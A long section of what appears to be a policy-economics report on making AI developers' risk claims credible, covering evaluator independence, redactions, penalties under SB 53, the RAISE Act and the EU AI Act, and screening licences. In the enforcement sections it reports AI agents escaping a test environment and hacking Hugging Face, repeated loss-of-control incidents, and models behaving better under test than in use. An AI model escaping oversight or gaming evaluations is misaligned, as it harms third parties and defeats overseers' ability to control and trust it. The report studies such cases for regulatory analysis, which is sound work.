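In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that it falls short of what Altman promised. He adds that Goodfire's work looks like a contract to help OpenAI, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Such work may well make models safer, but a regulator would probably learn less from it than from an assessment written for outsiders.

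### Money and independence

METR and Transluce avoid the simplest conflict of interest in the Gujarat case by refusing fees. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that the organisation takes no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. Access is also valuable, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited back could lose it by embarrassing the developer, even if the developer makes no threats. Transluce and OpenAI, for example, plan to follow their pilot with a broader one in early 2027, whose details are still open.

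Donations create weaker ties. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted gifts. If these gifts influence its work at OpenAI, they could as easily make it harsher as more lenient, because its largest donors work for a rival. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects to the whole field. He finds the same people moving between evaluators, AI companies and charities connected to effective altruism, a movement that has put much of its money into AI risk. His evidence concerns careers and funding, and doesn't show that any evaluator changed a finding. The direction of any bias is also unclear, because a donor worried about AI may prefer alarming results, while a donor with shares in a developer may prefer reassuring ones.

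Anthropic is paying another of its evaluators, Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses adopt AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. This arrangement is much closer to the old system in Gujarat. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic concedes that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic aims to produce a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded evaluators. Pooled funding would remove the fee as a source of pressure, but the Gujarat experiment also took the choice of auditor away from the plant. Both AI companies still choose their evaluators, and OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff who take part, to screen for security risks and conflicts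 of interest.

### Redactions, delays and the developers' case for them

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was an early trial of how much an evaluator with deep access can tell the public. METR examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, and could state its main conclusions about risk freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

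METR's access showed that Anthropic's public statement about AI's effect on its research was true but vague, in a way that made the effect sound smaller. In August, the company had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible, although it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

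Redaction was much lighter earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and apart from exceptions marked in the text, none of the four removed information that was important to the report's conclusions. METR was assessing whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. The pace of a company's research is more commercially sensitive, so the contrast doesn't show that Anthropic has become more secretive.

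Developers have good reasons for some of these limits, since published details can help rivals and attackers. The risk from attackers is also the best argument for delaying publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's principles for assessors, which include time to fix problems before publication, as is normal for software flaws. Evaluators can misunderstand what they see in an unfamiliar company, so a check for factual errors protects readers too. A developer that had to publish everything evaluators saw would also show them less.

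These reasons justify withholding evidence more readily than withholding conclusions. A regulator in the running example needs only a pass or a flag, so a bare result is as useful to it as a full report if it knows the test's accuracy and trusts the evaluator. Other readers of a redacted report have to take the test's accuracy and the evaluator's reliability on trust, so the evaluator's independence matters more as the developer removes more. OpenAI sends the complete version of Transluce's findings to a safety committee of its foundation's board, and sending the regulator a copy would reveal no more to rivals.

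The ban on results from internal-only models is harder to defend. Outsiders know least about these systems, and an evaluator barred from reporting on them can't warn the public even in general terms. Apollo's terms contain a more useful rule, under which OpenAI may request the removal of confidential evidence but not "simply because a finding is unfavorable". Someone still has to decide whether confidentiality is the real reason for a request. Anthropic itself decides whether material from its evaluations falls into a protected category.

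### Government testing institutes

Governments can pay for evaluation themselves, without relying on fees or gifts from developers. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation test advanced models, and OpenAI listed both among its partners in 2025. Public evaluators can employ staff with security clearance and give ministers results that would be unsafe to publish.

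Public funding doesn't guarantee an institute access to models. Britain founded its institute without the power to demand access, and the American one began testing under voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. An institute that depends on voluntary access faces some of the same pressure as a non-profit, because a developer could be slower to share its next model after a damaging report. The government that funds the institute may also have its own preferences, especially if it sees the developer as a national champion.

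A government institute could be most useful as a check on other evaluators. In Gujarat, independent engineers repeated only a sample of the auditors' measurements, and an institute could retest a random sample of the models that private evaluators had passed. It would need the same version of each model and tools comparable to those the private evaluators used. Solaiman warns that reproducing a test may also require access to the model's weights, which would give the institute, or anyone who broke into it, a complete copy of the system.

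## Disclosure duties, penalties and reputation

Evaluators can examine only a few systems, but developers make statements about their systems all year to officials, investors and the press. The law can make those statements more believable, even if nobody checks each one, as long as developers stand to lose enough from being caught lying.

### How large the penalty must be

Let q be the chance that somebody catches a false statement and F the loss that follows, so that a liar expects to lose qF. A low-type developer gains B − R by passing for the high type, and it stops exaggerating when

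qF ≥ B − R.

When strict rules cost a developer more than a reputation for powerful models earns, only the high type has a reason to lie. It stops understating its capabilities when the expected penalty, qF, is at least R − B, the cost of strict rules minus the value of the reputation.

In the running example, B − R is 3. If q is 0.25, F must reach 12, or $1.2 billion. If B is lowered to 2, the high type gains only 1 by understating, and an F of 4 is enough.

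| Chance of being caught (q) | F that stops exaggeration (B = 6, R = 3) | F that stops understatement (B = 2, R = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $6 billion | $2 billion |
| 10% | $3 billion | $1 billion |
| 25% | $1.2 billion | $400 million |
| 50% | $600 million | $200 million |
| 100% | $300 million | $100 million |

Understatement leaves fewer traces than exaggeration, so the two columns should probably be read at different detection rates. If outsiders catch 25% of exaggerations but only 5% of understatements, understatement needs a penalty of $2 billion and exaggeration $1.2 billion, even though understatement is the smaller lie.

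A penalty for lying burdens honest developers less than the costly signals discussed earlier. A high type had to spend at least 1.5 on such a signal, but under a penalty it can truthfully say "powerful" and keep the whole 3. This advantage depends on courts rarely punishing true statements. If they wrongly punish 5% of them, lying raises the low type's risk of punishment by 20 percentage points instead of 25, and the penalty F must rise to 15 to deter lying.

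Losses other than fines also count. If a court makes a developer that lied hand back its gain of 3, a further loss of 9 is enough. But a company can't lose more than it has, so a $1.2 billion penalty deters a start-up worth $500 million no more than a $500 million penalty would.

### What smaller penalties achieve

A penalty below the threshold can still reduce lying. Suppose every high type says "powerful" and low types say it just often enough that lying and honesty give them the same payoff. A liar's payoff is 6μ − 3 − qF and an honest low type's is 0, so the belief after "powerful" is μ = (3 + qF)/6.

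| F, with q = 0.25 | Low types that lie | Belief after "powerful" | High type's payoff | Regulator's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 12.5% | 0.67 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 5% | 0.83 | 2 | 0.16 |
| 12 | 0% | 1 | 3 | 0 |

With no penalty, this is the fragile pattern of warnings from the first section, in which the high type had no reason to speak. Any penalty gives it a reason to speak. However, when qF is below about 1.7, there is also a worse equilibrium, in which so many low types exaggerate that the regulator ignores the warnings. At F = 4, for instance, every developer could say "powerful". The regulator's belief would stay at 0.2 and rules would stay light. A low type would earn 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, slightly more than the 0 it would get by admitting that its system is ordinary, and the regulator's expected loss would remain 2.0.

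Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) studies what happens when capability comes in degrees and bigger lies reduce the sender's payoff more. As in Crawford and Sobel's model, the sender knows a number t between 0 and 1 and wants the listener to respond with t + b. Here, claiming x also reduces the sender's payoff by a lying cost, which we can write as w(x − t)², where w scales the cost.

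Suppose each type makes a different claim, so that listeners can work out t. A sender that raises its claim slightly, to pass for a slightly higher type, gains at the rate 2b from the listener's response and pays at the rate 2w(x − t) times the slope of the claims, x′. In equilibrium these must balance:

w(x − t)x′ = b.

The lowest type tells the truth. Higher types exaggerate, by an amount that soon levels off at b/w. With b = 0.1 and w = 1, most senders overstate t by about 0.1, and listeners who know this subtract 0.1 and learn the truth. Senders near the top can't exaggerate by that much without exceeding the maximum, so they all claim the maximum.

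| Weight on lying (w), with b = 0.1 | Usual exaggeration | Types that all claim the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | Above 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.10 | Above 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.05 | Above 0.93 |

Listeners who understand the exaggeration aren't misled by it, but senders have to keep exaggerating because listeners would subtract 0.1 from a plain statement too. If a developer describes its system modestly while the rest of the industry uses superlatives, the system will seem weaker than it is.

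The information lost to lying depends on whether developers want to overstate or understate what their systems can do. When they exaggerate to investors, the investors cannot rank the most powerful systems. When they instead understate hazards to a regulator, developers of the least hazardous systems all report them as harmless, but the regulator can still work out how dangerous the others are. Moderate penalties for understatement therefore serve a regulator fairly well, provided it knows b and w.

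### What the statutes punish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect at the start of 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), forbids developers of the largest models to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. The ban does not cover ordinary boasts about a model's intelligence. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert help with weapons of mass destruction, an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

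The ban also exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, although the ban also applies to smaller ones. Amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature.

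New York's RAISE Act contains an almost identical ban, according to the text published by the New York State Senate, but it doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027. New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and gives private parties no right to sue under the Act. Large developers must also register with the state, and can owe $1,000 a day if they fail to register or to correct false information in the registration, under New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

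Under Article 101 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in reply to a formal request. The Commission gained that power on August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provision does not cover what the company tells investors or the press.

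| Law | Status in December 2026 | Maximum fine | Compared with the $1.2 billion in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | $1 million per violation | 1,200 times too small |
| RAISE Act (New York) | In force from January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | 400 to 1,200 times too small |
| AI Act, Article 101 (EU) | In force | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | Large enough if turnover is at least $40 billion |

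Even if California caught every lie, a single $1 million penalty would deter only lies worth less than $1 million to the company. In the running example, it reduces the gain from exaggerating by a third of one per cent. A company that repeats a false claim may commit many violations, but it would take 1,200 violations, each fined the maximum, to reach the threshold. The European figure is also a maximum, and the Commission must keep fines proportionate, so it is unlikely to fine a company 3% of its turnover for a first misleading answer.

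The state fines might still matter in cases where little money is at stake, such as a safety report that staff have padded to save themselves work. A proven violation can also hurt a company far more than the fine itself, by damaging its reputation with customers, judges and other regulators.

### Holding companies to their own frameworks

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers mostly choose what to promise in it, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if they break those promises. The framework is therefore a tied-hands signal of the kind Fearon described, enforced by the state.

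In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). In a framework published in May, OpenAI said it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. It then released GPT-5.6 in preview, GPT-5.6 in full and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. It did publish assessments under an older internal scheme, but the Midas Project says that scheme doesn't cover loss of control.

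OpenAI told Forlini it was "confident" in its compliance and said the newer framework explains how its existing practices match legal requirements. Anyone can check that the tiers are missing from the published documents, so q is close to 1 for this kind of breach. No court has ruled on whether the omission breaks the law.

The case also gives other companies a reason to write weaker frameworks, because a developer that promises no tiers can't be sued for leaving them out. SB 53 limits this by requiring every framework to address ten subjects, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the risks of internal use, but it doesn't say how demanding the thresholds must be.

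### The federal inquiry and California's lawsuit

Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that no general federal law requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour in their models. Publicly traded companies must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, can act against a company that misrepresents the safety of its products.

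The FTC began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reported the investigation on September 30. Two weeks later, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi's source said the agency wanted marketing materials as well as records of security incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). With both, investigators can compare what a company told customers with what it knew at the time. The FTC has not publicly accused either company of deception.

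California went further on November 16, when its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The case centres on the July attack in which OpenAI's experimental agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's older Unfair Competition Law (section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code) and public-nuisance law (section 3494 of the Civil Code) instead of SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models in secure environments under constant monitoring, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.

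Bonta also alleges that OpenAI withheld information from the state. According to the complaint, the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) adds that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27. If the allegation is right, readers of the public list had reason to think it far more complete than it was. The gap matters less if the other incidents were minor, and an incomplete list need not be misleading if the company says it is incomplete.

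OpenAI rejects the suit's premise. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the state appears to be singling out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company says it has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand such behaviour. In a statement, it lists a technical report, a separate independent report, notices to affected organisations and stronger safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

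California seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business arm. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two would owe $400,000 in total. The sum could be much larger if the court counted misleading communications. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. That total almost equals the gain from exaggeration in the running example, so a penalty of that size would deter the low type only if detection were certain.

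The state also wants restitution, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices. An order that stopped a company from training or testing a model could cost it more than any of the fines, because rivals would keep developing theirs. Older consumer law may therefore add more to F than the new AI statutes do.

### What raises the chance of being caught

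Raising q can deter exaggeration as much as raising F. Suppose an official audit has a 5% chance of exposing a false statement, a whistleblower has a 10% chance, and a victim or outside researcher has a 12% chance, all independent. Together these make q about 0.25. If better protection for whistleblowers doubled their chance to 20%, q would rise to 0.33 and the loss needed to stop exaggeration would fall from $1.2 billion to about $900 million.

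Under SB 53, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. New York will require reports within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Both states exempt the reports from public-records law. Officials can compare a company's public statements with its private reports, but investors can't. California will publish only anonymous totals.

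California's definition of a reportable incident is narrow enough to leave out the best-known incident so far. In *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that state officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the reporting threshold. Most of the law's categories require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. One covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. According to the legislative analysis, amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

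Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. The company may have changed its mind about the risk, but it also made the request after the attack had become public. By then, a wider reporting duty would harm OpenAI less and would apply to rivals whose incidents outsiders might not yet know about.

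Staff know things that outside tests would not reveal. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against covered employees who tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report through it.

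These rules cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports criticism that late amendments had narrowed eligibility, and the legislative analysis confirms that one of them removed contractors. An engineer who overhears that a safety report is false may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law narrows this gap by protecting other employees who report violations of SB 53. But neither they nor the employees covered by SB 53 can assume that it protects them if they go to the press.

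A resignation can be more persuasive than a complaint, because an employee who leaves over safety may give up valuable shares. But it reveals less, since former staff often can't discuss what they saw. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit papers to take back shares that departing employees had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. A company can use such contracts to lower q considerably without saying anything false.

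Outsiders detected the Hugging Face attack first. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Merken and Scarcella note that outside researchers have since identified further incidents that they link to OpenAI's agents. Victims and researchers can expose a system that reaches the open internet, but they can't see a worrying result in a laboratory, and the company may have no clear duty to disclose it. Journalists can't learn of it either unless an insider talks to them.

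New auditors may help with part of this. California passed two laws in its 2026 session, AB 1405 and SB 813, that create a state-recognised framework for AI audits, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). New York's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

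More enforcement could also make companies say less. A reader of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects in a comment that a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk gives companies a reason to avoid the subject. The good-faith exemption weakens this objection, and the law requires large developers to summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model. But interviews and blog posts are optional, and even a small chance of a lawsuit could deter a company that gains little from an honest warning.

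### When a reputation is worth protecting

Lost trust could be the largest part of F. Suppose a developer that listeners believe earns v more each year than one they don't, and that it values next year's income at δ times this year's. If a lie costs it that trust for good, it loses vδ/(1 − δ), and it stays honest when

q · vδ/(1 − δ) ≥ B − R.

With q = 0.25 and δ = 0.9, trust must be worth at least 1.33 a year, or $133 million. If the company values next year's income at half of this year's (δ = 0.5), trust must be worth at least 12 a year, or $1.2 billion. Reputation therefore restrains an established company more than one that is about to run out of money or one that expects a single model to decide the competition.

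Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) shows why a good record can mislead. In Sobel's model, the listener doesn't know whether the sender is a friend, who shares its interests, or an enemy, who wants to deceive it. An enemy tells the truth when little is at stake to build trust, then deceives the listener once the stakes are high enough to justify losing that trust. A developer's years of accurate reports on modest systems are therefore weaker evidence that it will report honestly on a system that could make it dominant. If the gain from one lie rose tenfold, trust would have to be worth $1.33 billion a year, instead of $133 million, to deter it.

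In the simplest version of the model, one lie permanently exposes a dishonest sender. Tests of AI systems are less conclusive, so a developer whose reassurance turns out to be wrong can often blame the test. In a study of financial tipsters, Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque (1992) showed that people with imperfect inside information can mislead the market repeatedly, because listeners attribute some of the errors to bad luck and the liar loses only some credibility each time.

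For reputation to deter deception, the regulator must also be willing to act on honest statements. If it ignores everything developers say, they have no reason to fear losing its trust. A regulator could make its trust valuable by giving faster decisions to developers with accurate records, but it would then be more exposed to the late deception in Sobel's model.

Evidence on whether AI companies keep their promises is mixed. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight promises made from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On securing model weights, 11 companies scored zero. The scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company that scored zero may have kept its security arrangements secret. But a company risks little damage to its reputation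 by breaking a promise that outsiders can't check. The wide spread of scores also suggests that the companies near the bottom didn't expect a poor record to harm them much.

### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

A company can't be punished for hiding a result it never obtained. In the running example, a developer that doesn't know its own type earns 1.2 if it runs no test, and 0.6 on average if it tests and must publish the result. Even a free test would therefore lower its payoff by 0.6, so the developer doesn't test, and a strictly enforced duty to disclose leaves the regulator's expected loss at 2.0.

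In the five-level example of unravelling, developers benefited from testing because they could hide bad results. If they must publish every result, silence means only that a developer ran no test. Tested and untested developers then both average 3, so even the smallest testing cost makes it better not to test.

Steven Shavell analysed this trade-off in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994). Sellers who are allowed to withhold bad news investigate their products too much, since they profit from good results and can hide bad ones. A duty to disclose makes them investigate less. Shavell still favours the duty for sellers, because a seller who finds something useful to buyers can charge for it. That reasoning is weaker for dangerous capabilities, because many of the people a test would protect are not customers and pay the developer nothing.

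Some of SB 53's wording creates this problem. Developers have 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, so a company with poor monitoring has less to report. Large developers must summarise the risk assessments they carry out under their own frameworks, and a thin framework requires few. Companies will still run tests that help them sell or improve a product, but they are most likely to drop tests for abilities with no legal market, such as designing pathogens.

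The usual remedy is to require companies to run the test as well as disclose the result. In the running example, the penalty for not testing has to exceed only 0.6, or about $60 million, plus the cost of the test, because regulators can easily see whether a company has filed a test report and q is therefore close to 1. Lies that are hard to catch require a penalty of $1.2 billion. Even the smaller penalty is far above the American caps. The EU's AI Act contains a duty of this kind. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour.

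A developer that wants to avoid a bad result could comply with a duty to test by running a weak test, which would miss many hazardous systems. The duty therefore needs to specify how hard the testers must try, including the time, tools and model versions they must use, and someone other than the developer has to check that they have done so.

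## Licences and menus that make developers sort themselves

A regulator can offer developers a choice of terms and learn from what each one picks, instead of ordering them all to take the same test. Economists call this *screening*. The side without the information moves first, offering a menu designed so that different types choose different options. Insurers screen drivers by offering a cheap policy with a large excess and a more expensive one with a small excess. Drivers who expect few accidents tend to pick the cheap policy, and their choice is better evidence than what they say about their driving.

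In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, the Harvard economist Fryer explains that sweeping rules often go wrong because regulators can't observe a developer's costs, motives or daily behaviour, and the developer knows this and acts strategically. He says some companies he works with have dropped hiring algorithms that chose more on merit than people did, because the legal risk wasn't worth it. He doesn't name the companies, so the example is hard to check. A menu would at least let companies with different costs choose different terms.

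### Why the informed side keeps a rent

The *revelation principle*, which Allan Gibbard and Roger Myerson developed in the 1970s, simplifies working out what menus can do. Whatever a regulator can achieve with a menu, it can also achieve by asking the developer for its type, if it first promises each type the option that type would have picked from the menu. A developer that lied would get an option it would have passed over, so it tells the truth. If no set of promises makes honesty worthwhile for every type, no menu can separate the types either. Asking in this way differs from cheap talk because the regulator commits to its response before it hears the answer.

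*Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) used this approach to set prices and subsidies for a firm that alone knows its costs. Suppose a monopolist's cost is equally likely to be $2 or $4 a unit, and customers buy 10 − p units at a price of p dollars. A regulator that knew the cost would set the price equal to it. If the regulator relied on the firm's word, a firm with a cost of $2 would report $4, sell six units and make a profit of $12. To get an honest report, the regulator must let the low-cost firm earn the same $12 for telling the truth, for example through a subsidy. Economists call this profit an *information rent*.

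The regulator can reduce the rent by making the high-cost option less attractive. If it sets a price of $6 for firms that report a cost of $4, those firms sell only four units, and a tax of $8 takes away their profit. A low-cost firm that lied would now earn 4 × 4 − 8 = $8, so its rent falls by $4. The higher price also destroys $2 of value whenever the cost is $4. Since the two costs are equally likely, a regulator that cares only about consumers and taxpayers is better off, and $6 is its best price.

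Baron and Myerson mention a simpler policy of giving the firm the whole social surplus and letting it choose the price. The firm would then price at cost, as the regulator wants, but it would keep all the benefit, worth $32 or $18 in this example. *Regulating a Monopoly with Quality Choice under Asymmetric Information* extends the model and finds that hidden costs reduce quality as well as quantity. If safety is a kind of quality, a regulator that doesn't know what safety costs may have to accept less of it.

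Safety regulators can rarely pay subsidies. *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers* (Amador and Bagwell, 2022) shows that when the regulator and firms can't exchange payments, the best policy may be a single price cap, sometimes one so low that the highest-cost firms leave the market. A uniform rule can therefore be the best option even when regulators know that firms differ.

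### An audit that only low types want

A regulator can't sort the types in the running example by selling exemptions from strict rules. Those rules cost both types 3, so both would pay the same price to avoid them. If delay cost a high type 4 because its product was more valuable, only high types, whose systems are hazardous, would buy exemptions at a price of 3.5. The regulator needs an option that low types value more than high types do, and it can create one with a test that low types are more likely to pass.

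Suppose strict rules apply by default, but a developer may pay 0.5 for an audit. A developer that passes gets light rules, and one that fails pays a further 2. Low types pass 95% of the time and high types 10%.

| | Low type | High type |
|---|---|---|
| Expected saving from light rules | 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 | 0.10 × 3 = 0.30 |
| Expected cost of failing | 0.05 × 2 = 0.10 | 0.90 × 2 = 1.80 |
| Audit fee | 0.50 | 0.50 |
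| Value of entering the audit | 2.25 | −2.00 |

Low types take the test and high types accept strict rules. The regulator makes a mistake only when a low type fails, so its expected loss is 0.8 × 0.05 × 4 = 0.16. If it made everyone take the same test, its expected loss would rise to 0.36, because a tenth of high types would pass. The menu does better because it also uses what developers know about their own systems.

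A menu can make up for a poor test. If high types passed half the time, they would gain nothing by entering. Doubling the penalty for failure, from 2 to 4, would lower their payoff to −1, while low types, which seldom fail, would still gain 2.15.

### What happens when investors are watching

These figures leave out investors. If investors can see who skips the audit, and only high types skip it, skipping earns a developer the full market gain of 6. A low type that enters the audit saves 2.25 but gives up the gain of 6, so it would rather skip too.

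As more low types skip the audit, investors become less confident that a developer who skips is a high type. Low types are indifferent between skipping and entering when that belief has fallen to 0.375, because the market gain from skipping is then 6 × 0.375 = 2.25, the same as the value of entering. About 42% of low types then skip. The regulator still puts strict rules on everyone who skips, since 0.375 is above its threshold of 0.286, and its expected loss rises to 1.43. If B were above 11.25, every low type would skip.

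| Arrangement | Regulator's expected loss |
|---|---|
| Strict rules for everyone | 3.2 |
| Light rules for everyone | 2.0 |
| Optional audit, investors see who enters | 1.43 |
| Compulsory audit | 0.36 |
| Optional audit, investors learn nothing | 0.16 |

One fix is to keep the choice confidential, but hiding the list of entrants isn't enough, because strict rules delay products and restrict customers, and investors will notice. If investors could see only which rules applied, about 35% of low types would still skip the audit. High types would also want to break the secrecy, because a high type earns 1.2 − 3 = −1.8 while investors know nothing and 3 if it can prove that it turned the audit down. The secrecy would therefore have to bind developers as well as officials, which is harder than keeping a hazard report from rivals and may conflict with a listed company's duties to its shareholders.

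The regulator could instead pay low types to enter. Each low type would need another 3.75 to make up for the lost market gain, which averages 3.0 across all developers. That average is more than twice the 1.27 the regulator would save.

A compulsory audit avoids the problem, because every developer must take it and so taking it doesn't reveal a developer's type. The regulator should then drop the penalty for failing, which no longer keeps high types out and gives them a reason to hide what their systems can do. If the results are public, a developer that fails earns 4.9 from the market and loses 3 to strict rules, which leaves 1.9, while one that passes earns about 0.2, so high types prefer to fail. With a penalty of 2, they would end up at −0.1 and prefer to pass. In the running example, a compulsory audit without a penalty looks safer unless the regulator can reliably keep a secret.

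### Licences that pay according to evidence

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, by Singh and colleagues, studies licences that are less crude than an audit with two outcomes, because they let a provider earn more, up to a cap, the better its test evidence. Every provider pays an entry fee. The regulator wants only compliant providers to enter, so it aims for terms under which each compliant provider expects a profit on at least one licence and no non-compliant provider expects to recover its fee on any.

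Singh and colleagues prove that such licences exist if and only if the *evidence distributions* of non-compliant providers form a closed and convex set. An evidence distribution gives the probability of each test result that a provider's system could produce. The set is *convex* if every random mixture of two non-compliant distributions is also non-compliant. It is *closed* if it includes its boundary, so a system exactly at the limit counts as non-compliant.

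Suppose a service must give harmful answers to fewer than 6% of questions in each of two subjects, biology and cybersecurity. Model A gives them to 10% of biology questions and no cybersecurity questions, and Model B does the reverse, so both fail. A provider that sends each question to A or B with equal probability gives harmful answers to 5% of questions in each subject, so it meets both limits without improving either model.

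No licence can admit the mixture while keeping out both A and B. The mixture's expected earnings on any licence are the average of what A and B would earn on it. If neither A nor B can expect to recover the fee, the mixture can't either, so the regulator shuts out a service that meets its rules. If the mixture can expect a profit, so can at least one of A and B.

A checklist creates this problem because a system that misses any one item is non-compliant. Each item may be enforceable alone even if the whole list isn't. Singh and colleagues suggest either treating mixtures of failing systems as failures too, which shuts out some compliant providers, or replacing the checklist with a weighted score. In the example, a rule that the two rates must average less than 5% fails A, B and the even mixture, but it would pass a model that gives harmful answers to 9% of biology questions and none in cybersecurity.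 For hazards as serious as weapons design, a regulator might reasonably keep the checklist and accept that its licences will sort some providers wrongly. It would also have reason to distrust the mixture, since an attacker can repeat a question until the more dangerous model answers.

Singh and colleagues tried their licences on two image classifiers that told land birds from water birds. One relied heavily on photo backgrounds, which the rules forbade. With an entry fee of 15, the compliant classifier's licence grew to the cap of 250, and the other classifier never recovered its fee. This test was far simpler than licensing an advanced AI system. The theorem also defines compliance by the evidence, so it offers no protection against a model that behaves better during tests than in use.

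### When the developer is sincerely wrong

All these menus rely on developers knowing their own type. In the audit example, a developer enters if it thinks its chance of passing is above 50%. A high type that wrongly believes this would enter too, although its real chance is 10%.

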